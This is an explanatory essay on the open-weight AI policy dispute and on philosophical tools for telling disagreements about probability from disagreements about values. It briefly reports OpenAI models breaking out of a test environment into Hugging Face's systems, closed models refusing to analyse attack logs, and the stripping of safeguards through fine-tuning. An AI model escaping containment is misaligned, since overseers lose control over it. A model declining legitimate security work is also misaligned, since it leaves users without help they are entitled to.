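# Do open-source and AI safety advocates disagree about probabilities or about values?

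## What are open-weight advocates and safety advocates arguing about?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should remain free to publish such models as they become more capable. Open-weight advocates oppose restrictions on release, or would accept them only with proof of harm. Safety advocates want to limit or attach conditions to the release of the most capable models, because they think these models could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, or could themselves escape human control. Few safety advocates want to ban all open-weight models, and few open-weight advocates deny that publishing weights carries risks, so it is hard to identify exactly what the two groups disagree about.

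### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a continuation. Its weights are the numbers inside that function, which training adjusts over an enormous quantity of text until the continuations become useful. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defines weights as "the learned parameters determining how models process information" and treats openness as a matter of degree. The developer of an open-source model in the strict sense releases the code and training data along with the weights, while the developer of an open-weight model may keep the code and data private. The dispute is about the weights because anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model without anything further from its developer.

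The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the developer's own machines compute the answers. The developer can therefore log requests and scan them for signs of misuse. It can train the model to decline some requests or block them with a filter. It can also suspend a customer, quickly correct a fault for everyone, or withdraw the model altogether.

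Someone who publishes weights keeps almost none of this control. The copies run on other people's machines, where the publisher can't see requests or install filters. The model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. In a joint November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from the newest model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of computing. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, already carries versions of leading Chinese models without their refusals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. A publisher can still attach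 a licence, and some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, but a licence restrains people who fear a lawsuit and doesn't let the publisher switch a model off.

Some open-weight models fit on a personal computer, but others need specialised hardware, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Many users of the largest models therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor use and refuse requests much as a closed developer does. But a customer turned away by one host can run the same weights with another.

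The features of open-weight models that worry safety advocates also benefit users. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can raise the price or retire the version they depend on. Thomson Reuters uses Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "substantially retrained" the model and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure (carried by CNA as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, built their own model on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sometimes users benefit because no developer can refuse their request. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, closed commercial models declined the job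 on security grounds, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*).

For some advocates, open weights are a matter of ownership as well as convenience. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the safety camp, grants that an AI can truly be its user's property only if the user holds the weights. Under any other arrangement, a company provides the AI as a service on its own terms. Alexander compares the two conditions to those of a yeoman and a serf.

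### Marginal risk

Both sides need a way to say how dangerous a given release is, and the usual measure is marginal risk: the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. In symbols,

marginal risk = P(harm if the developer publishes) − P(harm if the developer does not).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of malicious groups would succeed at some attack using search engines, textbooks and existing models, and that 3% would succeed if they also had a newly published model. The marginal risk of publishing that model is the difference, 1 percentage point.

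Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk at some baseline, and people can choose different baselines. An advocate who compares an open model with a closed model of equal ability will ask how well the closed developer's monitoring works and whether thieves could steal its weights. One who compares a new American release with what Chinese developers have already published may find that the release adds almost no risk. Under the second comparison, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can carry a large total risk even if each has a small marginal risk. Two people who agree on every probability can still report different marginal risks if one uses last month's models as the baseline and the other uses a world with no capable open models.

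### The exchange of July 2026

The two sides clashed publicly in the last week of July 2026. About a week earlier, Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington then began to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026), *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Ideas under discussion included banning American firms from using Chinese open-weight models and imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories that officials accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On Friday 24 July a coalition of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, including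 Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. This led David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On Monday 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website.

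The two sides differ little on the benefits of open weights. Microsoft and its co-signatories claim that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one from scratch; create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications; and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Amodei accepts the claims about access and supplier dependence outright, and the claim about competition "at least for some use cases". He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

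Both sides also agree about the basic hazard. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are published, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei gives the same reasons for thinking that open models may be riskier than closed ones. Guardrails are difficult to apply, use is difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. Both he and the signatories conclude that prohibition is the wrong response, and he writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He argues that banning Chinese models from American business would shield companies like his own from competition without affecting attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

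The two documents use similar wording about distillation but may agree less in substance. The companies defend it as an ordinary technique and ask lawmakers to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", a phrase Amodei endorses. But he also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips, along with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Both measures address what he calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He says it is irrelevant to that danger whether such a government publishes its weights, so a large part of his reply is about China and not about openness.

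His disagreement with the letter is about two claims. He denies that open-weight models "necessarily" make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access to capabilities "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case.

The signatories claim that open weights let a wide community of researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop protections, and that AI safety "may depend" on giving more people the means to do so. They did not write "necessarily". Their claim is compatible with what Amodei says about guardrails. Outside researchers may well learn more about how to make a model safe when they can study its weights, but a malicious user who has the weights may still remove any protection they devise. How much each point matters depends on facts missing from both documents, such as how often outside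 work on open models has produced a protection that survives fine-tuning.

The claim about defenders has a similar gap. The Microsoft letter argues that because attackers already use advanced AI, cybersecurity defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Amodei answers with biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into production. Both could be right about their own fields, since a company can patch a server in an afternoon but vaccinating a population takes far longer. The evidence on attackers and defenders, which a later section covers, is therefore best read one domain at a time.

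The two sides do, however, disagree about what to do while the facts are unclear. In their hedged form, the letter's claims are that openness may help safety and may help defenders, which does not by itself show that governments should avoid restrictions. That conclusion needs either a stronger factual claim, close to the one Amodei rejects, or a rule for what to do in the meantime. The signatories have such a rule. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. Amodei's rule is that testing, rather than a decision made in advance, should show whether open models pose an increased risk, and that it should be compulsory and come before release. Each side thus accuses the other of assuming what it ought to find out. The letter's rule would let a developer publish a model until someone shows harm, while Amodei's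 would require the model to pass the tests first.

The signatories praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the letter's most visible champion, wrote in a statement for a December hearing in Washington that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". The two rules are close if a failed laboratory test counts as a demonstrated harm, but far apart if only an actual attack counts.

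Amodei does not directly answer one of the letter's claims. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they too can fail or be breached, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in few hands. Amodei neither accepts nor rejects this claim when he lists his points of agreement and disagreement with the letter, though his call to test closed models along with open ones addresses part of it. The objection to concentration is also partly about who holds power, which testing does not address.

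The two camps are not fixed. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and on 28 July its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. As Axios observed, the companies' positions mostly match their commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and Anthropic earns its revenue from a model that nobody else can run. But Google and OpenAI signed against what looks like their own interest, and a company's interest does not settle whether its argument is sound.

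### The range of positions

The July exchange covers only the middle of the range of positions. The most permissive position is that governments should not restrict open weights at all, and hardly anyone with influence holds it without reservation. The Trump administration comes closest, since it leaves American models out of the government's pre-release tests, but officials have kept the option of reviewing them later.

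The next position, held by Microsoft and its co-signatories, is that open weights should be restricted only after demonstrated harm. Scott Alexander, who is on the safety side, also supports waiting. In Astral Codex Ten, he recommends that safety advocates state their prediction and take no action against open weights until a first, limited disaster persuades governments to act. The companies would wait because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, whereas Alexander expects harm but thinks it will come first on a small scale. Whether it is safe to rely on that is a question of acceptable risk.

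Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. It would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He admits that it would have to be global to be effective, and would need the Chinese government's agreement. A sceptic can reply that this would in effect ban open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten points out that Anthropic supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei defends the proposal by saying that new training methods may make open models safer, and cites research that Anthropic carried out with the company AE Studio. The effect on open models depends largely on what the test measures. If examiners test models with their safeguards in place, open and closed models face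 the same standard. If they test what a model can do with its safeguards removed, which is the realistic condition for published weights, a closed developer can pass by pointing to its monitoring, but a publisher of weights has nothing comparable to offer.

Staged release means publishing a model gradually, first to selected testers or in weaker versions, and to everyone only after problems have had time to surface. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions over about nine months. Nobody in the July exchange asked for staged release, but something like it happens anyway, because the strongest models are closed and open ones catch up later. In a July estimate that Hedlin cites, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Astral Codex Ten considers this lag a protection,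 since it gives time to see a danger and prepare. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China object that a six-month margin no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite Zhipu's latest model, which an American developer judged comparable to Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview at building software exploits. Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before. Five months is within the Institute's range, so the example is more a reason not to be complacent about a lag of that length than a reason to doubt the estimate.

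The most restrictive view is that nobody should release the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Open-weight advocates argue against this position most often, but it is hard to find anyone leading a campaign for it. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and that he knows of none that makes opposition to open weights the centrepiece of its work, although he may have missed one. A few have proposed policies under which open weights could not survive, and they describe that result as collateral damage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent proposal, a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. It would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which could include stopping a release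 of weights, but it would not ban publishing weights in general.

### Where American policy stands

As of early December 2026, American policy follows neither document. In June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that relays American press accounts, describes the framework the White House showed companies on 4 August. Developers would submit models voluntarily, and the framework would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, though open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities advance sharply. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen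 Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

Chinese models get different treatment. An order that became public in October bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November the two House chairmen asked for a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and for a national initiative to build American open-weight models, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. The administration has discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but at the time of CNA's report officials had stopped short of restricting the models or punishing their makers. The Commerce Department has moved toward Amodei's proposal on chips. On 16 November it issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas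 data centres, Lau and colleagues report.

Washington distinguishes between models by country of origin, while Amodei would distinguish between them by capability. Washington's approach does little about the hazard that he and the signatories both describe, since a person who wants to misuse a model can download it regardless of who made it. The policy may change now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced models, to widen the reporting of safety incidents. Industry groups are already lobbying before the new Congress meets. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked legislators to keep open-weight models available and pointed to their lower costs.

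Lawmakers will hear these arguments as a dispute about danger, and they partly are. Evidence could change a person's mind about how far biology favours the attacker, and about whether outside researchers can build protections that survive fine-tuning. It is less clear that evidence could decide who must prove what before a release, or how much it matters that people own the tools they depend on.

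## How can a disagreement about probabilities be told from one about values?

People's arguments in a policy dispute are a poor guide to what divides them. An open-weight advocate who cares most about liberty has good reason to tell a legislator that the danger of a pandemic is small, because that argument may persuade someone who cares less about liberty. A safety advocate who would not accept even a small danger has the same reason to call it large. Finding out whether they disagree about probabilities or values requires asking what policy each would support if the other's estimates were correct.

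### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew the underlying distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their desires, plans or preferences cannot both be satisfied. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Smith thinks that his and Jones's anniversary is in June and Jones thinks it is in July. A marriage certificate would settle this disagreement in belief. Stevenson's own example of disagreement in attitude is two friends who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other at a quiet one. They may know everything about the restaurants and still disagree until both want to go to the same place.

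In another of his examples, which is closer to the dispute over open weights, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because she worries about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Someone who heard only the mother would think they disagreed about how dangerous football is.

Disagreement in attitude is different from disagreement about attitudes. If one person claims that most programmers want open weights and another denies it, they disagree in belief, and a survey could settle the matter.

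Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, they want different things, and they may also disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits. He held that the disagreement in attitude makes the dispute a moral one, because it determines when the dispute ends. The dispute continues while the two sides have different aims, even if they agree on every fact, and ends once they want the same thing, even if some facts remain in doubt. Something like this happened on one point in July 2026, when Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter all rejected a ban but disagreed about whether open models help defenders.

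To tell whether a belief or an attitude lies behind a choice, Stevenson varies one and holds the other constant. He imagines a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may think the move is strong, or may know that it is weak and play it out of charity. Whether the expert used the opening would depend on the desire to win if beliefs about the opening were fixed, and on those beliefs if the desire to win were fixed.

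### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Roger Pielke, of the University of Colorado, draws a similar distinction between political issues in *Values*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). He argues that science plays one role where people share values and uncertainty is low, and a different role where neither is true. According to a review in American Scientist, he asks readers to picture themselves in an auditorium with 50 other people, facing either an approaching tornado or a decision about abortion.

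David Pannell, of the University of Western Australia, adapts Pielke's tornado example in Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007). People can shelter in the basement, which is fairly safe, or travel to a tornado shelter, which is completely safe if they arrive before the storm. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast of the tornado's path and timing mostly settles what to do. When a community decides whether to allow abortion, medical facts may have some influence, but morality and religion mostly determine the outcome. Each side is likely to pick out the scientific evidence that supports the position it already holds. Among the contrasts Pannell lists from Pielke is that people use information to evaluate options in tornado politics and to justify existing decisions in abortion politics. Pielke does not regard either kind of politics as better than the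 other.

Pielke criticizes what he calls the linear model, the view that agreement on the science must come before agreement on policy. Another review, *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis, explains that the model breaks down once people's values diverge. Pielke also claims that more knowledge can increase uncertainty, and that people sometimes settle conflicts over values without any new science. If he is right, a government that responds to every dispute by commissioning another study may sometimes do so when no finding would help.

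The dispute over open weights has features of both kinds. Nobody wants an engineered pandemic, just as nobody in the auditorium wants to die in a tornado. But both camps also select their evidence, as people do in abortion politics. This does not prove that they disagree about values, because a person with a firm factual belief may also ignore inconvenient findings. Two people may disagree only about the odds, while another pair who make the same arguments disagree about what matters. Pielke's contrast is therefore most useful as a description of two extremes, and placing a particular pair between them requires a test that can be applied to individuals.

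### The exchange test

The exchange test extends Stevenson's reasoning about the chess player to two people who disagree. Each adopts the other's probabilities but keeps their own values. If this changes one person's verdict, the probability is a crux for them, meaning a claim on which changing their mind would also change their verdict.

The tester first picks a single decision, such as whether a developer may publish a particular model's weights. Both people must measure marginal risk from the same baseline. Each person gives a verdict, the probability of harm behind it, and whatever they weigh against that harm. The tester checks that the verdict follows from these. If it doesn't, the person has left out a reason and needs to supply it. The two people then swap probabilities, and each works out a verdict again.

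The following numbers are invented. An open-weight advocate and a safety advocate both consider a pandemic that would kill a million people. The open-weight advocate thinks publishing a certain model would add 0.0001, or one in 10,000, to the yearly probability of such a pandemic, which gives 100 expected deaths a year. The safety advocate thinks it would add 0.01, or one in 100, which gives 10,000.

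In case one, he considers the benefits of release as valuable as saving 5,000 lives a year, and she considers them as valuable as saving 1,000. Both use the same rule:

release if B > p × 1,000,000,

where B is the value of the benefits in lives a year and p is the added yearly probability of the pandemic.

In case two, he values the benefits at 50,000 lives a year because he includes people's liberty to use and change the model. She no longer weighs benefits against deaths, and instead refuses any release that adds more than one in 100,000 to the yearly probability. A later section compares ceilings of this sort that people have proposed for AI.

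| Person (invented numbers) | Verdict on own estimate | Verdict on the other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Case one, open-weight advocate: benefits worth 5,000 lives | 100 deaths: release | 10,000 deaths: restrict |
| Case one, safety advocate: benefits worth 1,000 lives | 10,000 deaths: restrict | 100 deaths: release |
| Case two, open-weight advocate: benefits worth 50,000 lives | 100 deaths: release | 10,000 deaths: release |
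| Case two, safety advocate: ceiling of 0.00001 | 0.01 is over the ceiling: restrict | 0.0001 is over the ceiling: restrict |

In case one both people change their verdict, so their dispute is about probabilities, but in case two neither does. In both cases he puts the risk at one in 10,000 and wants release, while she puts it at one in 100 and wants restriction, so a listener who heard only their estimates and verdicts could not tell the cases apart.

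Swapping their values instead of their probabilities confirms this, because the verdicts change only in case two. In case one, he still favours release if he uses her figure of 1,000 lives, since he expects only 100 deaths. She still favours restriction if she uses his figure of 5,000, since she expects 10,000. In case two, he would refuse release under her ceiling, because his own estimate is ten times that limit. She would accept release if she valued the benefits at 50,000 lives.

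In case one, each person has a break-even probability, at which the expected deaths equal the benefits. His is 0.005 and hers is 0.001. Evidence would end their dispute only if it brought both their estimates below 0.001 or both above 0.005. If a study convinced them both that the true figure was 0.003, they would each expect 3,000 deaths a year, but he would still favour release and she would still favour restriction. Their disagreement would then be entirely about values.

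Case two has the same structure, but the gap between the two people's thresholds is much wider. He would favour restriction if he put the added probability above 0.05, and she would accept release if she put it at no more than 0.00001. The top of that range is 5,000 times the bottom, compared with five times in case one. Evidence could still change either person's position, but it would have to support an estimate far more extreme than either now holds. A dispute is therefore about values only over a range of estimates, and the same two people might agree at once about a much more dangerous model.

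Sometimes accepting the other side's probability estimate would change only one person's verdict. In a dispute between the open-weight advocate from case one and the safety advocate from case two, he would change his verdict if he accepted her estimate, but she would keep hers if she accepted his. Only evidence for her estimate would therefore end their dispute. This doesn't make her less reasonable, because she has only set a stricter limit. He would also keep his verdict, even after accepting her estimate, if the model's benefits were worth 50,000 lives to him.

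### Attitudes to risk

The rule in case one multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and compares the result with the benefits. This is a simple form of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. On that account, two people who assign the same probabilities and values to the outcomes must make the same choice. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they need not, because people also differ in how willing they are to risk something worse for a chance of something better.

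Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more money. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he cares about the gamble as a whole and would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first.

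Buchak thinks this explanation fails, partly because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of the same people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Write u for the value a person puts on each sum. The first preference implies that

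0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m),

and the second preference implies the opposite inequality. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected utility. Yet the choices seem reasonable to many people, because certainty matters to them.

Buchak's alternative keeps probabilities and values and adds a risk function, r. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

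where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the same result as expected utility theory. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better counts for less, and a coin flip between nothing and $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount.

The same formula can divide two people who agree on every probability and value in the pandemic example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both put the added probability of a million-death pandemic at 0.0001 and value the benefits of release at 150 lives a year. One weighs outcomes by their probabilities and favours release, since 150 is more than the expected loss of 100. The other uses r(p) = p². The probability of avoiding the pandemic is 0.9999, and its square is about 0.9998, so this person treats the pandemic as if its probability were 0.0002. The expected loss becomes 200 lives,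 so this person favours restriction. Exchanging probabilities or values would change neither verdict, since theirs are the same, but exchanging risk functions would change both.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster, so this difference matters only when the benefits and the expected deaths are fairly close. Someone who valued the benefits at 1,000 lives and refused any added probability of a pandemic above 0.00001 would need a function close to r(p) = p¹⁰⁰, which gives the pandemic about 100 times its ordinary weight. Even that function would not quite describe the safety advocate in case two, whose limit on the added probability stays the same however large the benefits are.

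Pielke's tornado example avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes, survival and death. As long as r rises with p, everyone who wants to survive will choose the option that makes survival more likely, however cautious they are. A decision to publish weights has many possible outcomes, so people who share a forecast can still disagree because their attitudes to risk differ.

Buchak says that the risk function describes how a person pursues several aims when they may not achieve them all. In her view it is neither a belief about how likely things are to go badly nor a desire for more or less risk. Some decision theorists disagree and treat attitudes to risk as part of how a person values outcomes. Defenders of expected utility theory hold that r(p) = p is the only rational choice, which would make the cautious person mistaken. These disputes affect what to call the disagreement,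 but on any of these views, better estimates of the pandemic's probability would not remove it.

### How much evidence is enough

People state probabilities in the examples so far, but in public they more often make claims such as "there is no evidence that open models help terrorists" or "nobody has shown that this model is safe". The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), gave a reason to think that such claims contain value judgements.

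Rudner argues that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

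Two people can therefore agree on a probability and still make claims about the facts that sound opposed. Suppose both think there is a one in ten chance that a new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. One says the evidence doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and the other says it doesn't show that the model is safe. Both are right, but they disagree about whether it is worse to withhold a harmless model or to publish a dangerous one. The signatories' rule of waiting for demonstrated harm and Amodei's rule of testing first differ in the same way.

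Rudner considers the objection that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to accept it. He answers that reporting a probability means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is correct, which also requires a value judgement.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defends the view that Rudner rejected. He considers a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who means to inoculate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who means to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe can't serve both, but a scientist who gives them a probability lets each decide in light of what is at stake. Jeffrey concludes that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses at all, including hypotheses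 about probabilities. He admits that his view has serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is useful for the exchange test even if his philosophy of science is wrong. An evaluator who reports an added probability of 0.0001 leaves both camps free to apply their own values, whereas one who declares a model safe has decided how much risk is acceptable, and neither camp can easily undo that decision. Rudner's objection still has some force, since the evaluator has to decide when the evidence justifies that number rather than another. If the evaluator gives a range instead, the tester can run the exchange at both ends. In case one, the safety advocate would accept release at any probability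 between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so the evaluator's choice within that range would not affect her verdict.

Some people will not give a probability, and they may have good reason. Jeffrey reports that the most influential statisticians of his time thought many hypotheses had no justifiable probability. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax rule for such cases, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. A safety advocate who follows it would not use the other side's probability, so the exchange test will put her in case two. But Wald also showed that, under weak conditions, someone calculating with the least favourable probabilities would make the same choice. So the tester can't tell from her choices alone whether she is very cautious or very pessimistic, and has to ask for her reasons.

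Jeffrey regards minimax as too cautious for general use. He accepts that following it is wise in some conditions, but says nobody has explained what those conditions are. The rule also gives less guidance on open weights than it may appear to, because both release and restriction can end in disaster. A safety advocate may think the worst result of release is a pandemic, while an open-weight advocate may think the worst result of restriction is a government that controls everyone's access to AI. They would have to rank these disasters before they could apply the rule.

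### Estimates that follow values

Values can also affect which probability a person believes. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. In one experiment, he, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked a large, nationally representative sample of American adults whether they regarded certain scientists as experts on climate change, nuclear waste disposal or guns. The scientists were fictional and had strong academic credentials, and the researchers randomly varied whether a scientist described the risk as high or low. They had also measured the participants' values, such as how far they favoured hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over collective responsibility.

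In one experiment, participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert when the researchers assigned him the position common among people with the participants' values, even though his credentials stayed the same. If people judge experts this way, opposing groups may hear the same testimony and form different ideas of what most experts think.

The participants weren't necessarily irrational. Someone with good grounds to think a risk is high has some reason to doubt a scientist who calls it low, just as they would doubt a thermometer that read 40 degrees in a snowstorm. The experiment does not distinguish that kind of inference from group loyalty. It also tested members of the public on topics that had divided Americans for years, so it is only indirect evidence about specialists who argue over AI.

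In the exchange test, the open-weight advocate in case one supposes that the probability is 0.01 and changes his verdict. This shows that his verdict depends on the probability, but not that any evidence would persuade him to believe 0.01. If he values independence from large companies, he may distrust an estimate because a large company produced it, as David Sacks and others distrusted Anthropic's motives in July. A dispute can therefore be about probabilities and still persist for years. Testing whether evidence would change his estimate would require asking him in advance which findings would change it and by how much, then checking whether he revised it when they arrived.

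### Objections to the split

Kahan's finding and Rudner's argument both suggest that facts and values are harder to separate than the worked example implies. The open-weight advocate in case two valued the benefits of release at 50,000 lives a year, and the test treated this figure as a value, but part of it may be a prediction. For example, 45,000 of the 50,000 might come from his belief that keeping models closed adds 0.045 to the yearly probability of a tyranny that kills a million people. The safety advocate puts that increase at 0.0001. If he adopts this estimate as well as her estimate of the pandemic, he values the benefits at 5,100 lives, expects 10,000 deaths, and now favours restriction. In that case, the test pointed to a disagreement about values only because it changed his estimate of the pandemic but not his estimate of tyranny.

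Her ceiling may also depend on a prediction. She might set it at 0.00001 because she thinks experts underestimate rare disasters and wants a margin for error. In that case, she could raise it if evaluators built up a good record. The tester should therefore ask both people why they hold their values, and exchange every probability that comes up in the answers. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values.

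Values also determine which facts people think worth estimating. According to an Oxford University Press summary of one of Stevenson's essays, the disagreement in attitude in a moral argument determines which disputed beliefs are relevant. The worked example was about deaths in a pandemic because both people had agreed to discuss them. A person who cares mainly about privacy, or about the independence of small countries, might never have chosen that outcome and might refuse to measure the benefits of openness in lives. The tester can include other harms and benefits, but if one side will not compare them with deaths on any scale, the tester cannot calculate a break-even probability and can only ask for a verdict on each estimate.

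A philosopher might also object that values are themselves beliefs. Stevenson thought that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes, and that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. Many philosophers think instead that moral claims are true or false. On their view, the person who values liberty at 50,000 lives a year may be mistaken, and he and the safety advocate would then disagree in belief about morality. The exchange test works on either view, because it requires only that someone could change their mind about the pandemic without changing their mind about the worth of liberty. Discussion may still resolve a disagreement in attitude. Stevenson allowed that people who want different things can influence each other, with benefit to both.

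The objections show that the exchange test has a narrower use than its two simple cases suggest. It can show, for two particular people and a particular decision, whether the difference between their probability estimates is enough to explain their different verdicts. It cannot classify an entire public controversy as one about facts or one about values, or explain why anyone holds the estimate they do. The tester needs each person's probabilities for all the harms they have in mind, including the harms of restriction, and needs to ask separately about their attitude to risk and the strength of evidence they require. Rudner thought that objectivity in science lay at least partly in being precise about the value judgements an inquiry involves. The exchange test requires people to state those judgements, so a safety advocate with a fixed ceiling on risk cannot present her refusal as a finding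 about pandemics, and an open-weight advocate cannot present his love of liberty as a low estimate of the risk.

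## Do they disagree about how much open models help attackers?

The pandemic example in the exchange test used invented probabilities. Real ones are hard to obtain because no epidemic so far has a known link to an AI model, and no ethical experiment could show who would manage to start one. Researchers have instead measured uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools, and have asked experts to estimate the danger. Open-weight advocates and safety advocates interpret these results differently, and much of their disagreement is about models that did not yet exist at the time of the research.

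### The 2023 exchange over biology

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the danger in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They asked 17 people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from almost none to graduate level, to play terrorists trying to obtain a historical influenza virus. The researchers picked a virus they thought unlikely to cause a pandemic today. The participants asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model. Meta, its developer, had trained one version to refuse such requests, and outsiders had trained the other to answer them.

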